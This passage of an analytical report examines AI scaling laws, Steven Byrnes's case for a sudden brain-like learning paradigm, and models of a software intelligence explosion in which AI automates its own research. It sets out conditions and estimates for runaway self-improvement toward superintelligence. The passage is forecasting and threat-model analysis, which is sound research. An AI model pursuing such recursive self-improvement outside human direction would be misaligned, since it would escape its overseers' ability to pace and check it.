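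Muon, the optimizer behind the 40% saving quoted earlier, is the standard example of a gain in the constant alone. Chen and colleagues found that its advantage over the usual optimizer, Adam, stayed constant when they widened models at a fixed depth. But when they increased depth along with width, as developers normally do, the advantage shrank with scale. Whether a method improves only the constant can therefore depend on how the models grow. Wang cites a study by Volkova and colleagues in which forecasts for different optimizers became more stable when the optimizers were assumed to share one set of exponents and differ only in how efficiently they used resources. This supports treating optimizers as changes to the constant, though sharing exponents can also make forecasts more stable because there is less to estimate from noisy data.

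### Symmetry in networks for atomic forces

Research outside language modeling gives a clearer reason for an exponent to depend on architecture. Chemists train networks to predict the forces on the atoms in a molecule. If the molecule turns, the forces turn with it. An equivariant network has this symmetry built into its layers, while an ordinary network has to learn it from examples of molecules in many orientations. Wang, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) found that building in the symmetry changes the exponents for parameters, data and compute.

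The designers knew an exact fact about the problem and built it into the network, as with convolutional networks on artificial grammars. The result therefore gives less reason to expect the exponent to change in language, but it shows that exponents can change outside toy problems too.

### What replication would need

No independent replication of the growth result seems to have appeared so far. A replication would first need to tune both designs separately and check the tuning at the largest size in the experiment, not just the smallest. The risk that poor tuning distorts an exponent isn't limited to language models. In particle physics, *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) reports that better-tuned settings and larger datasets gave different exponents from earlier work for how best to divide compute between model and data. In the newer fit, model size and data grow equally fast, as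 they do in Chinchilla's law but not in Kaplan's earlier one.

The replication should also fit each design's exponent freely. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) derives a compute multiplier that is the same at every scale by assuming that the two architectures share exponents, but the replication needs to test whether they do.

*ArchSpace* (2026), a proposed standard for testing new architectures, fits a separate floor, constant and exponent for each design, using five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. This would be a clear improvement on tests at a single size, but a hundredfold range is too small to reliably detect a slightly better exponent. A 5% better exponent raises the multiplier by less than a quarter over that range, and a fit that also has to estimate the floor could easily miss that difference. Over a 10,000-fold range, the multiplier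 would rise by about half. One of the standard's options also reuses the baseline's learning rate and batch size for designs similar to it, and a similar shortcut hid Operator-1's better exponent.

Finally, the data should come from a different source, because FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb and the same team used both. The standard transformer in their experiments did best with about 5 tokens per parameter, a quarter of Chinchilla's ratio, so even the baseline differs from what most other groups have measured. The advantage of growth might be larger or smaller at the much higher ratios common in commercial training.

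The most useful single experiment would be for another group to train a well-tuned standard transformer on the same text, with the same compute as the 7.4-billion-parameter run, and see whether its loss is higher by the 0.04 to 0.07 nats that the fitted laws imply. This would be cheap by industry standards, since the original run used sixteen Nvidia H100 chips.

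## The argument that a different kind of AI would make today's curves irrelevant

The transformer's roughly 40% better exponent and the 5% gains of 2026 both come from networks trained by gradient descent to predict text. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks the most powerful AI will learn in some other way. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that someone will discover a learning algorithm like the human brain's that needs a thousandth of the training compute GPT-4 used. He regards today's compute curves as irrelevant to such a system.

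### The premises

1. The human brain runs a learning algorithm that can invent science, build companies and send people to the Moon, and nobody understands it well enough to copy it.
2. Language models run a different algorithm, which will never do these things unaided, however much compute developers add.
3. Two learning algorithms can need very different amounts of compute to reach the same ability.

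Byrnes concludes that the most powerful AI will come from an algorithm nobody has found yet, and that curves fitted to language models can't show how much compute it will need.

Byrnes's evidence for the first premise is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he thinks it starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything it does. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans later invented farming and computers with no change to the cortex's design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers could find.

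He doesn't argue for the second premise. He observes that no existing AI could found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, expects this to stay true of language models, and says we will find out fairly soon. For the third premise, he cites the separate curves for LSTMs and transformers in the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues.

The first and third premises support the modest conclusion that someone who knows only the transformer's curve doesn't know where a brain-like system's curve would lie. They don't show that it would lie a thousand times lower. Byrnes gets that number from his opinions about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere. The second premise determines how much this matters to a forecaster. If language models can reach superintelligence, their curves are still worth watching, even if a more efficient method also exists.

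### Little compute and little research

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a thousandth of that, Byrnes's figure, is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed and could also train one from scratch. He expects developers to train on something more like ten H100s, which might take a couple of weeks.

Byrnes also expects very little research to separate the first impressive results from superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses it will take 0 to 30 person-years of work, spread over two years at most. If a single training run took the system past both thresholds, the gap could be days. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. Byrnes is much less definite about when the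 new paradigm will arrive, and tends to say 5 to 25 years.

His main reason for the low research figure is that people can learn a new trade without any change to their brain's design. Eight billion people share basically one design, and each can work out how to run a restaurant or steer a robot. Developers of language models, in contrast, collect data and build training exercises for particular kinds of work.

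He also thinks that imitating human text makes language models useful quickly but then limits them, because it's unclear how to take them far beyond what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the labour would go into making such a system work at all. After that, developers could improve it with more neurons, faster chips and many copies that share what they learn.

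Byrnes doesn't think the slow accumulation of better training methods for language models counts against this. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he calls the usual account of a long tail of improvements somewhat misleading. To the extent it's true, he attributes it to language models' dependence on data and compute, which he doesn't expect a brain-like system to share.

His view of language models has changed a little. In early 2026 he admitted that he was somewhat surprised by what they could do, and he no longer says they will "plateau", since they keep improving in some respects. But he still thought that millions of them, sealed in a box for thousands of years without new training data, would not build up new sciences as humanity did. Each new concept would have to build on earlier ones that were not in the training data. He thinks a context window can't hold that much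 new knowledge, and he doubts the models could keep updating their own parameters without locking in their mistakes.

### What thirty years of learning costs

Any figure for the brain's compute is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the same work, because the brain doesn't perform floating-point operations. Common estimates run from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. The table compares thirty years of brain activity with GPT-4 and with xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

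| Brain, FLOP per second | Thirty years, FLOP | GPT-4's training compute as a multiple | Grok 4's training compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 9.5 × 10^21 | 2,100 | 53,000 |
| 10^14 | 9.5 × 10^22 | 210 | 5,300 |
| 10^15 | 9.5 × 10^23 | 21 | 530 |
| 10^16 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 2.1 | 53 |
| 10^17 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 0.2 | 5 |

On the middle estimate, a person learns everything they know by thirty with about 500 times less compute than it took to train Grok 4. Byrnes's comparison is with GPT-4, however, and there the gap is only a factor of about 20. A budget of 2 × 10^22 FLOP covers thirty years only if the brain needs no more than about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, near the bottom of the range. Byrnes also allows "many months" for training on a single gaming card. Such a card can sustain something like 10^14 FLOP per second, so the total would come to a few times 10^21 FLOP, less than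 thirty years would require at even the lowest estimate.

A well-designed system might need less compute than the brain, since people sleep for a third of their lives and learn a lot that an AI wouldn't need. But the brain only proves that its abilities are possible with the compute it uses, not with less. If the low estimates of that compute are right, the brain shows that a thousandfold reduction from GPT-4 is possible. If the middle estimates are right, Byrnes needs an algorithm about 50 times more efficient than the brain, which is the only example he has.

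A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* objects to counting FLOP because moving data between memory and processor may limit a simulated brain more than arithmetic does. The point is reasonable, although the commenter's figures came from a chatbot and were unchecked.

### Whether evolution counts as training

The brain is also the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If all of that counts as training, no AI developer has come near the amount of training humans have had. One commenter asked why a forecaster should start from a human lifetime rather than something closer to evolutionary time, given how much more data evolution had. Another gave some weight to both, but less to evolution because it is so inefficient.

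The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Even if the whole genome described the brain, it could store less than 1% as much as that model, so evolution can't have passed on a large body of learned knowledge through the genome. Evolution looks more like a search for a good architecture, a learning rule and a set of drives, and a developer who knew the result wouldn't have to repeat the search. That favours Byrnes's use of a single lifetime to estimate how much training is needed. It also suggests that finding the algorithm may be hard, and his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work that remains after researchers have got it to do something impressive.

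Another commenter argues that a brain needs years of adult attention and plenty of examples to imitate, and knows of no brilliant thinker who grew up without human contact. Byrnes replies that deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no grammatical language to copy, created a new sign language. This is good evidence about grammar, but there is no similar evidence that children could reinvent a subject like calculus. Byrnes thinks some simulated environments and free access to the internet would probably be enough for an AI, so he isn't proposing to raise one in isolation.

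### Compute efficiency or data efficiency

The brain's advantage is much clearer for data than for compute. By thirty, a person has heard and read perhaps a billion words, while Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, over a thousand times as many. But Chinchilla used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in total, somewhat less than the middle estimate for a person. The brain therefore does roughly 2,000 times more computation per word than Chinchilla did per token.

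Whether the brain also uses compute better depends on which abilities one counts. Many people can run a shop, which Chinchilla couldn't, but few could match its MMLU score. If one cares mainly about the ability to figure out new things, as Byrnes does, the brain got far more from a similar amount of compute.

A brain-like algorithm that learned more from each example by thinking about it much longer would help developers who are running out of text, but it wouldn't let anyone train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. The data gap between people and language models may be smaller than it looks, because people take in far more information through their eyes and ears than a stream of words contains. That extra information can't explain most of the gap, though, since people who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason perfectly well.

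### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes addresses the objection that if a vastly better method existed, the companies that spend billions on AI should have found it by now. He associates this view with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI progress to be fairly continuous. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive as sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier, but his exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians have not proved despite a $1 million prize, but which might still have an elegant proof.

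These examples show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered for a long time. They are less convincing about an idea that thousands of well-paid people are looking for, because nobody spent billions of dollars trying to invent wheeled suitcases. Byrnes gives a better answer when he points to the cortex. Researchers know that it works, but they still can't reproduce it after decades of work and billions of dollars, so the algorithm can exist even though they have failed to find it.

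One commenter points out, however, that if decades of neuroscience haven't uncovered the algorithm, there is little reason to expect it in the next five or ten years. Another replies that cheap computing is new. This second commenter estimates that a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later, so many more people will be able to experiment at the scale of a brain. Even so, the second commenter would put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at only about 20% if progress on language models stalled.

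### Weaker versions first

Christiano's main point is that before a technology changes the world, a worse version has usually had a smaller but noticeable effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long predicted a sudden jump to superintelligence, answered in 2021 that the earlier versions may exist but be useless. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aircraft, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed.

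A prototype that is too weak to be useful can still provide evidence about scaling laws. The Wright brothers learned a great deal from their gliders, and researchers with a weak brain-like system could train it with several amounts of compute and plot the results. A forecaster who looked in the right place might therefore see the new curve before the system mattered. Byrnes expects hardly anyone to be looking, because the work will seem like one more niche subfield.

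Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives the most detailed reply in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the first workable version of a new paradigm to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. If a lifetime takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, that is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a little less than the training compute for Grok 4. A large company could afford this inefficient version long before a hobbyist could afford an efficient one. Greenblatt therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

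Byrnes thinks nobody would pay for the big cluster, because until the algorithm is nearly complete, language models will be better and cheaper at anything it can do. He also expects researchers to make it efficient while it's still a toy.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether an incomplete version improves when it gets more compute. Another commenter argues that it should, because evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many innovations, perhaps twenty, that help separately. Someone else replies that this needn't hold for people who copy the finished product. If you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece, even though its ancestors ran without it.

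Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates from the training record of AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, that ten times the compute raised its play by two to four standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, going from a skilled amateur to far above the best human would take 30 to 300 times more compute. That would be a serious obstacle for a method that already used the largest available cluster. But if Byrnes is right that a human-level system needs only 2 × 10^22 FLOP, 300 times more is still less than the compute used to train GPT-4, and any large laboratory could supply it at once.

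Greenblatt, a leading critic of Byrnes's scenario, gives about a 3% chance to a version of it in which a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He thinks a sudden jump of nearly the size Byrnes describes is more likely. He gives about a 10% chance to a jump worth at least two years of AI progress, perhaps 400 times the effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance to one at any time before extreme superintelligence.

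### Mixing the new method with language models

Developers might also combine a new paradigm with the old one. Greenblatt expects them to pair an early brain-like algorithm with a language model, or to use 10^26 FLOP to train it on human text, even though brains don't learn that way. Either approach would make the algorithm useful sooner and at a lower level of ability, so progress would look more continuous.

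Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A module that made her repeat his words in similar situations would interfere with her learning. He adds that the people who build language models already know about the brain's other useful parts, such as learning from errors in predicted reward. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Those programs played decently but were the wrong starting point for superhuman play.

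The Go example fits his argument poorly, because DeepMind trained the original AlphaGo on human games before it improved by playing against itself. Greenblatt also points out that, if language models resemble the older Go programs, they will automate a lot of human work before anything replaces them. In that case, the breakthrough would arrive in a world that language models had already changed considerably.

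Language models might also reach superintelligence first. Greenblatt gives about a 65% chance that they basically scale to human-level AI, assuming such AI arrives before 2035, and perhaps a 30% chance that they scale to superintelligence. He has little confidence in either number. Byrnes expects them not to reach superintelligence. He says he might not care if language models discovered the next paradigm themselves, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. It would still matter for forecasting, because today's curves would then help predict when the new paradigm arrives, even if they couldn't predict its efficiency.

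### From architectures to paradigms

One commenter disagrees with Byrnes, arguing that RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba all perform about as well as the transformer but not much better, so they probably share a bottleneck and most gains must come from scale. Another commenter replies that the bottleneck may be a property of the whole approach.

The second commenter's logic is sound. The experiments behind the first argument changed the layers of a network but kept gradient descent, next-token prediction and human text, so they can't measure how those three things affect the curves. The curves might be similar because of these shared parts, and a system with a different objective or learning rule would lack at least one of them.

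Even among ordinary architectures, finding many small gains doesn't rule out a large one. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, a few scale-dependent changes had large effects, though most details mattered little. Forethought treats the role of such changes as weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to estimate future progress.

Some experiments do vary part of a paradigm. In Patel and Han's comparison, six years of better data gave roughly a tenfold gain. The step to reasoning models, which learn partly from rewards for correct answers instead of only from imitation, gave a gain of about the same size. A thousandfold gain would be about as large as three such changes multiplied together. But two changes are a tiny sample, and both kept the transformer and gradient descent, so they can't rule out something much larger.

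The fact that architecture experiments leave other paradigms untested doesn't show that a new paradigm would be efficient. Most proposed learning algorithms do worse than the standard ones, and a brain-like algorithm could suit neurons but run badly on chips. The brain is a reason to take the possibility of a large efficiency gain seriously, more for data than for compute, but forecasters can't infer from it how large the gain would be on real hardware.

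### LeCun, Sutskever and Altman

Several prominent researchers and executives also expect a major new method, though they don't all mean a new paradigm. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He wants systems to learn how the world works, mostly from video, by predicting an abstract summary of what happens next. He left Meta to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, around that idea. In 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of video. After training on about another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm in unfamiliar rooms. V-JEPA 2 used little robot data, but it had already trained on a very large amount of video, and the result doesn't show how its compute compares with a language model's on the same task.

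Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in late 2025 that current models generalise far worse than people do, and that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. This is close to Byrnes's view that something basic is missing. But Safe Superintelligence works in secret, so outsiders can't check whether it has found what is missing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a more limited prediction, which doesn't depend on Byrnes being right about the brain. He predicts that someone will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Such an architecture could have a steeper scaling law, but it would not necessarily be a new paradigm.

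All three men lead companies that depend on investors' belief in future breakthroughs, and they have probably seen unpublished results. None of them seems to have published a compute curve for a new paradigm that outsiders could compare with the transformer's.

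## Where architectural discovery enters the model of an intelligence explosion

Byrnes's scenario requires one major discovery, which people could make without AI's help. The better-known route, a software intelligence explosion, could result from many small efficiency gains, each of which lets the same chips do more AI research. Whether progress then speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. The standard model of this process has no term for architecture, but its most important parameter depends on assumptions about architectures.

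### The feedback model

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from a toy case in which AI has just become able to do every task in AI software research and the stock of chips stays fixed. One AI researcher runs on those chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers.

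Suppose the second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Four researchers then need a little over a month for the next 4.5 papers, and each later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the one before. The whole series adds up to eight months, at which point efficiency would be infinite. If the second doubling instead takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

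In the general version, A stands for the efficiency of AI software (no longer for the constant in a scaling law) and R for research effort:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall pace. If λ (lambda) is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, the "stepping on toes" effect in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). β (beta) sets how fast improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

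While people do the research, R grows independently of A, through hiring for example. Software can then improve at a steady rate only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means A doubles λ/β times each time R doubles. That ratio is r, the returns to research effort. Eth and Davidson define r using cumulative rather than yearly effort, but the two double equally often when effort grows exponentially.

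Once AI does the research, R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases with A only if λ is greater than β (r > 1). Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Software efficiency after a year |
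|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 100 days | about 50-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 60 days | about 120-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | about 4,600-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 days | infinite after nine months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 days | infinite after less than three months |

Software can't become infinitely efficient. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall towards zero as software approaches its physical limits, but they see no reason why those limits should lie just above human ability. They also point out that progress can be fast even if r is below 1. They guess that automating research would cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two, because the chips that trained a system can run a very large number of copies of it. Those copies produce the first burst of progress, and r determines only what happens afterwards.

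### Estimates of r

Historical estimates of r divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. The best data Eth and Davidson had were for image recognition, where the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the number of researchers in the field and got a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For language models, Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested a value at least as high as for image recognition.

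They then adjust these figures upwards. Better fine-tuning and prompting multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might raise it by another factor of two. These adjustments give a best guess of 1 to 4. Finally, they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because hardware grew throughout the period the data covers and would not grow in a software intelligence explosion.

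The last range includes values above and below 1, so it allows either outcome, as did the unadjusted image recognition data. Each adjustment also depends on a judgement about a factor of two, which is larger than the factor of 1.5 between an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", which seems about as much as the evidence can support.

### A sudden gain in a smooth model

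In this model, software progress is a single smooth quantity, A. Eth and Davidson list new architectures among its sources, along with better data, training methods and prompting. A new architecture differs from a better learning-rate schedule only in how much it adds to A. Eth and Davidson stress that their argument doesn't need sudden jumps.

The history of language models looks less smooth. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the doublings in efficiency up to 2023. They describe long periods of small refinements, interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

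The formula implies, strangely, that a sudden gain in software efficiency can slow further progress. Suppose r is 0.8, λ is 1, and AI researchers find an architecture that makes software 1,000 times as efficient, both to train and to run. Research effort rises 1,000-fold, but the difficulty of further progress rises by a factor of 1,000^1.25, or about 5,600. Software then improves about 5.6 times more slowly than before the breakthrough.

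That happens because the formula makes difficulty depend only on how efficient software already is, however it got there. But a new architecture probably brings many untried improvements of its own. If the breakthrough left the difficulty unchanged, software would instead improve 1,000 times faster. The estimates of r don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they come from trends averaged over many years.

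A new paradigm might have a different r. As an outside check, Eth and Davidson look at a survey of algorithms across computer science, partly to see how fast software might progress if AI shifted to a very different method. On large problems, nearly half of the algorithm families had hardly improved in decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. These rates vary so widely that they are little help in predicting the returns to research on a method nobody has invented yet.

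Architectural improvements also take longer to put into use than better prompting or fine-tuning, which developers can add to a model they already have. Developers usually have to train a new architecture from scratch, and pretraining a leading model takes months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because developers can spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, they can cut the time to a third and still have ten times the effective compute. The delay would matter least for the largest discoveries. After a thousandfold gain, developers could shorten a two-month run to two days and still have about 30 times the effective compute.

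### How much progress came from growing compute

Developers' compute budgets grew throughout the period used to estimate r. If a share s of the measured progress, counted in doublings, would not have happened with fixed compute, then the value of r in a software intelligence explosion is closer to r(1 − s). An r of 1.2 would fall below 1 once s exceeded one sixth. Nobody has measured s, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that even a small contribution from growing compute could change the prediction.

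Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the same correction with a larger share. If algorithms would have improved half as fast with fixed training compute, r halves, which could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion. Halving happens to turn Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 into their range of 0.5 to 2, so halving the lower range would apply a correction of about this size twice.

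Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the reconstructed gain to two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the switch to Chinchilla's advice on model size. That share is not an estimate of s, because part of the gain from a scale-dependent change can come without any growth in compute. The transformer already had some advantage when it appeared, and only the later increase in that advantage came from larger compute budgets. Setting s to 0.88 would reduce even an r of 4 to about 0.5.

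Their extrapolated curves give a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from growing compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and about 1,300-fold at 2023 budgets, so growing compute contributed a factor of about 17. Counted in doublings, that is about 35% of the total gain of 3,360. With an s of 0.35, r would have to start above about 1.5 for progress to accelerate. This correction is much smaller than 88% would imply, but it still reverses the prediction for the median estimate from image recognition. The 35% figure is only as reliable as the extrapolation from very small models behind it.

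A defender of the explosion can also argue that if AI researchers discover an architecture while compute is fixed, they immediately get its full gain at the compute they already have. If the transformer had been invented in 2023, developers would have got the full 1,300-fold advantage at once, instead of a 77-fold advantage that grew over six years. Fixed compute stops the gains from old discoveries from growing with budgets, but it doesn't reduce the gain from a new one.

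This reply seems right, but it makes the explosion depend on new discoveries. A thousandfold gain at fixed compute could come from one architecture that is as big an advance as the transformer was at 2023 budgets. It could also come from 17 improvements of 50% each, but only if their gains multiplied. Small gains often overlap, as in the earlier example of four changes to the transformer.

The rate of large discoveries is almost unknown. There has been one major change of architecture in eleven years, which is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from one every two years to one every four centuries. If automated research made such changes ten times as frequent, the range would still run from one every ten weeks to one every forty years.

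*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which fixed compute stops an intelligence explosion completely. There, an AI's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but quality counts only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. Once the algorithms reach that limit, even great advances in design by AI researchers add nothing until developers get more chips.

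They also give a good reason to doubt that this is our situation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. They had no incentive to look for designs that need far more compute than anyone could buy, and couldn't have tested them. Researchers stuck with a fixed amount of compute would have reason to look for designs that make better use of it, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. The historical value of s may therefore partly reflect what researchers were looking for, in which case relying on it would understate the chance of an explosion.

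### Which baseline to measure from

The value of r also depends on the baseline for measuring efficiency. In the earlier example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer builds ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because the mixture-of-experts design saves the same factor of two every year.

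Both figures are correct. The LSTM falls further behind as budgets grow, so the compute it would need to match this year's model rises faster than the developer's budget. The increase from a 77-fold to a 1,300-fold advantage over six years is alone about 60% a year, and it requires no new ideas after 2017, only training larger versions of the same design.

For a software intelligence explosion, the relevant baseline is the best design now in use, at developers' current budget. Automated researchers will run on that design, so its growing lead over the LSTM doesn't help them. Part of the evidence for fast software progress uses an older baseline. Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time is a compromise between two estimates, one based on the falling price of running language models and the other an eight-month doubling time for training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. The second estimate comes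 from the same analysis as the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. If their explanation is right, some of those doublings could not happen at fixed compute.

Another way to avoid the problem is to fix the target instead of the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They use this as a simple measure of how much less training compute a given level of performance requires. By that measure, efficiency doubled about 9.5 times in seven years, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. Because the target stayed the same, each better method used less compute than the one before, so none of this gain can come from larger training runs. Of these figures, this is the most direct sign that software can keep improving without larger runs,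 though the experiments that led to the improvements may have relied on growing compute.

The 700-fold figure is uncertain because training time can also fall with faster chips or code that uses them better, and measuring loss reveals little about other abilities. Patel and Han's 1.57-fold yearly gain on benchmarks compounds to 15-fold over six years, while the rate behind the 700-fold figure would give about 275-fold.

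### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues work out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating on its own, without more people or chips. They express the answer in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if the product of three of them is above 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from AI capability) × (AI capability gained from algorithmic efficiency) > 1

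The first factor is r, which is again λ/β in the notation above. The other two, calibrated below, describe how much additional research an improvement in algorithms produces.

1. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year according to the 2024 analysis of language models. The number of staff at leading companies and the supply of AI chips also grew about threefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues use this as the growth of research effort. The two rates are equal, so r is about 1.

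2. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points on it, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth the same.

3. With an r of 1, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points more than double research effort. That requires an increase of roughly 15% per point.

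4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point.

Since 9% is less than 15%, they judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and research depends on more than labour, so the true return may be well under 9%.

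The calculation's weakness is that it uses an average return of 9% per point, while Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent return would be 19% per point, above the threshold. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that went to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than before, r may be below 1. Both corrections could be large, so the calculation is better evidence about the average of the past year and a half than about the present.

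Cunningham and colleagues and Eth and Davidson apply the same condition to different periods, which is why their conclusions seem opposed. Eth and Davidson assume that AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. The second and third factors in the three-factor formula then multiply to 1, and whether progress accelerates depends only on r. Cunningham and colleagues look at a period in which people still did much of the work. From their figures, that product is about 0.6, so r would have to be above roughly 1.7 for progress to accelerate. As AI takes over more of the research, the product should rise towards 1 and the required r should fall towards 1.

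When defining r, Cunningham and colleagues count both people and chips for experiments as research effort, while the estimates that Eth and Davidson use count only researchers. An r of exactly 1 is the borderline case, in which full automation would bring steady exponential growth, so the choice of what counts as research effort is enough to change the prediction.

In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when researchers make a model run faster, and less with architectures, which take many resources to check. They show that such uneven help can produce a spurt of progress that then stops. If AI can reduce only one of two equal parts of a system's compute use, even a 1,000-fold reduction in that part cuts the total by only about half. If the other part depends on the architecture, progress stalls until a human or an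 AI finds a better architecture.

Some improvements that are easy to check also have limited room for further gains. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. If this kind of work accelerated, it could look like the start of an intelligence explosion but end after a few doublings.

### Data or architecture as the source of progress

These models measure software progress as whatever improvement remains after accounting for compute. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for that remainder, because much of it comes from better training data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI also considers this possible.

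*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the experiment by Patel and Han described earlier, supports the claim at small scale. Over six years, data contributed 3.6 doublings and model recipes contributed 1.9, so about two thirds of the gain came from data. The two kinds of gain were largely independent, since adding an effect for each recipe to an effect for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in the scores.

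This is consistent with the finding that architecture dominated, because the two studies cover different periods. Patel and Han's recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, both of which are transformers. Their 1.9 doublings come from better optimizers, better starting values and small changes to the layers, so architecture accounts for only part of them. But their period contains no change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues include that change but ran no experiments with different datasets. Data may account for most of the ordinary progress since 2019, even though most progress since 2012 came from one architecture, the transformer.

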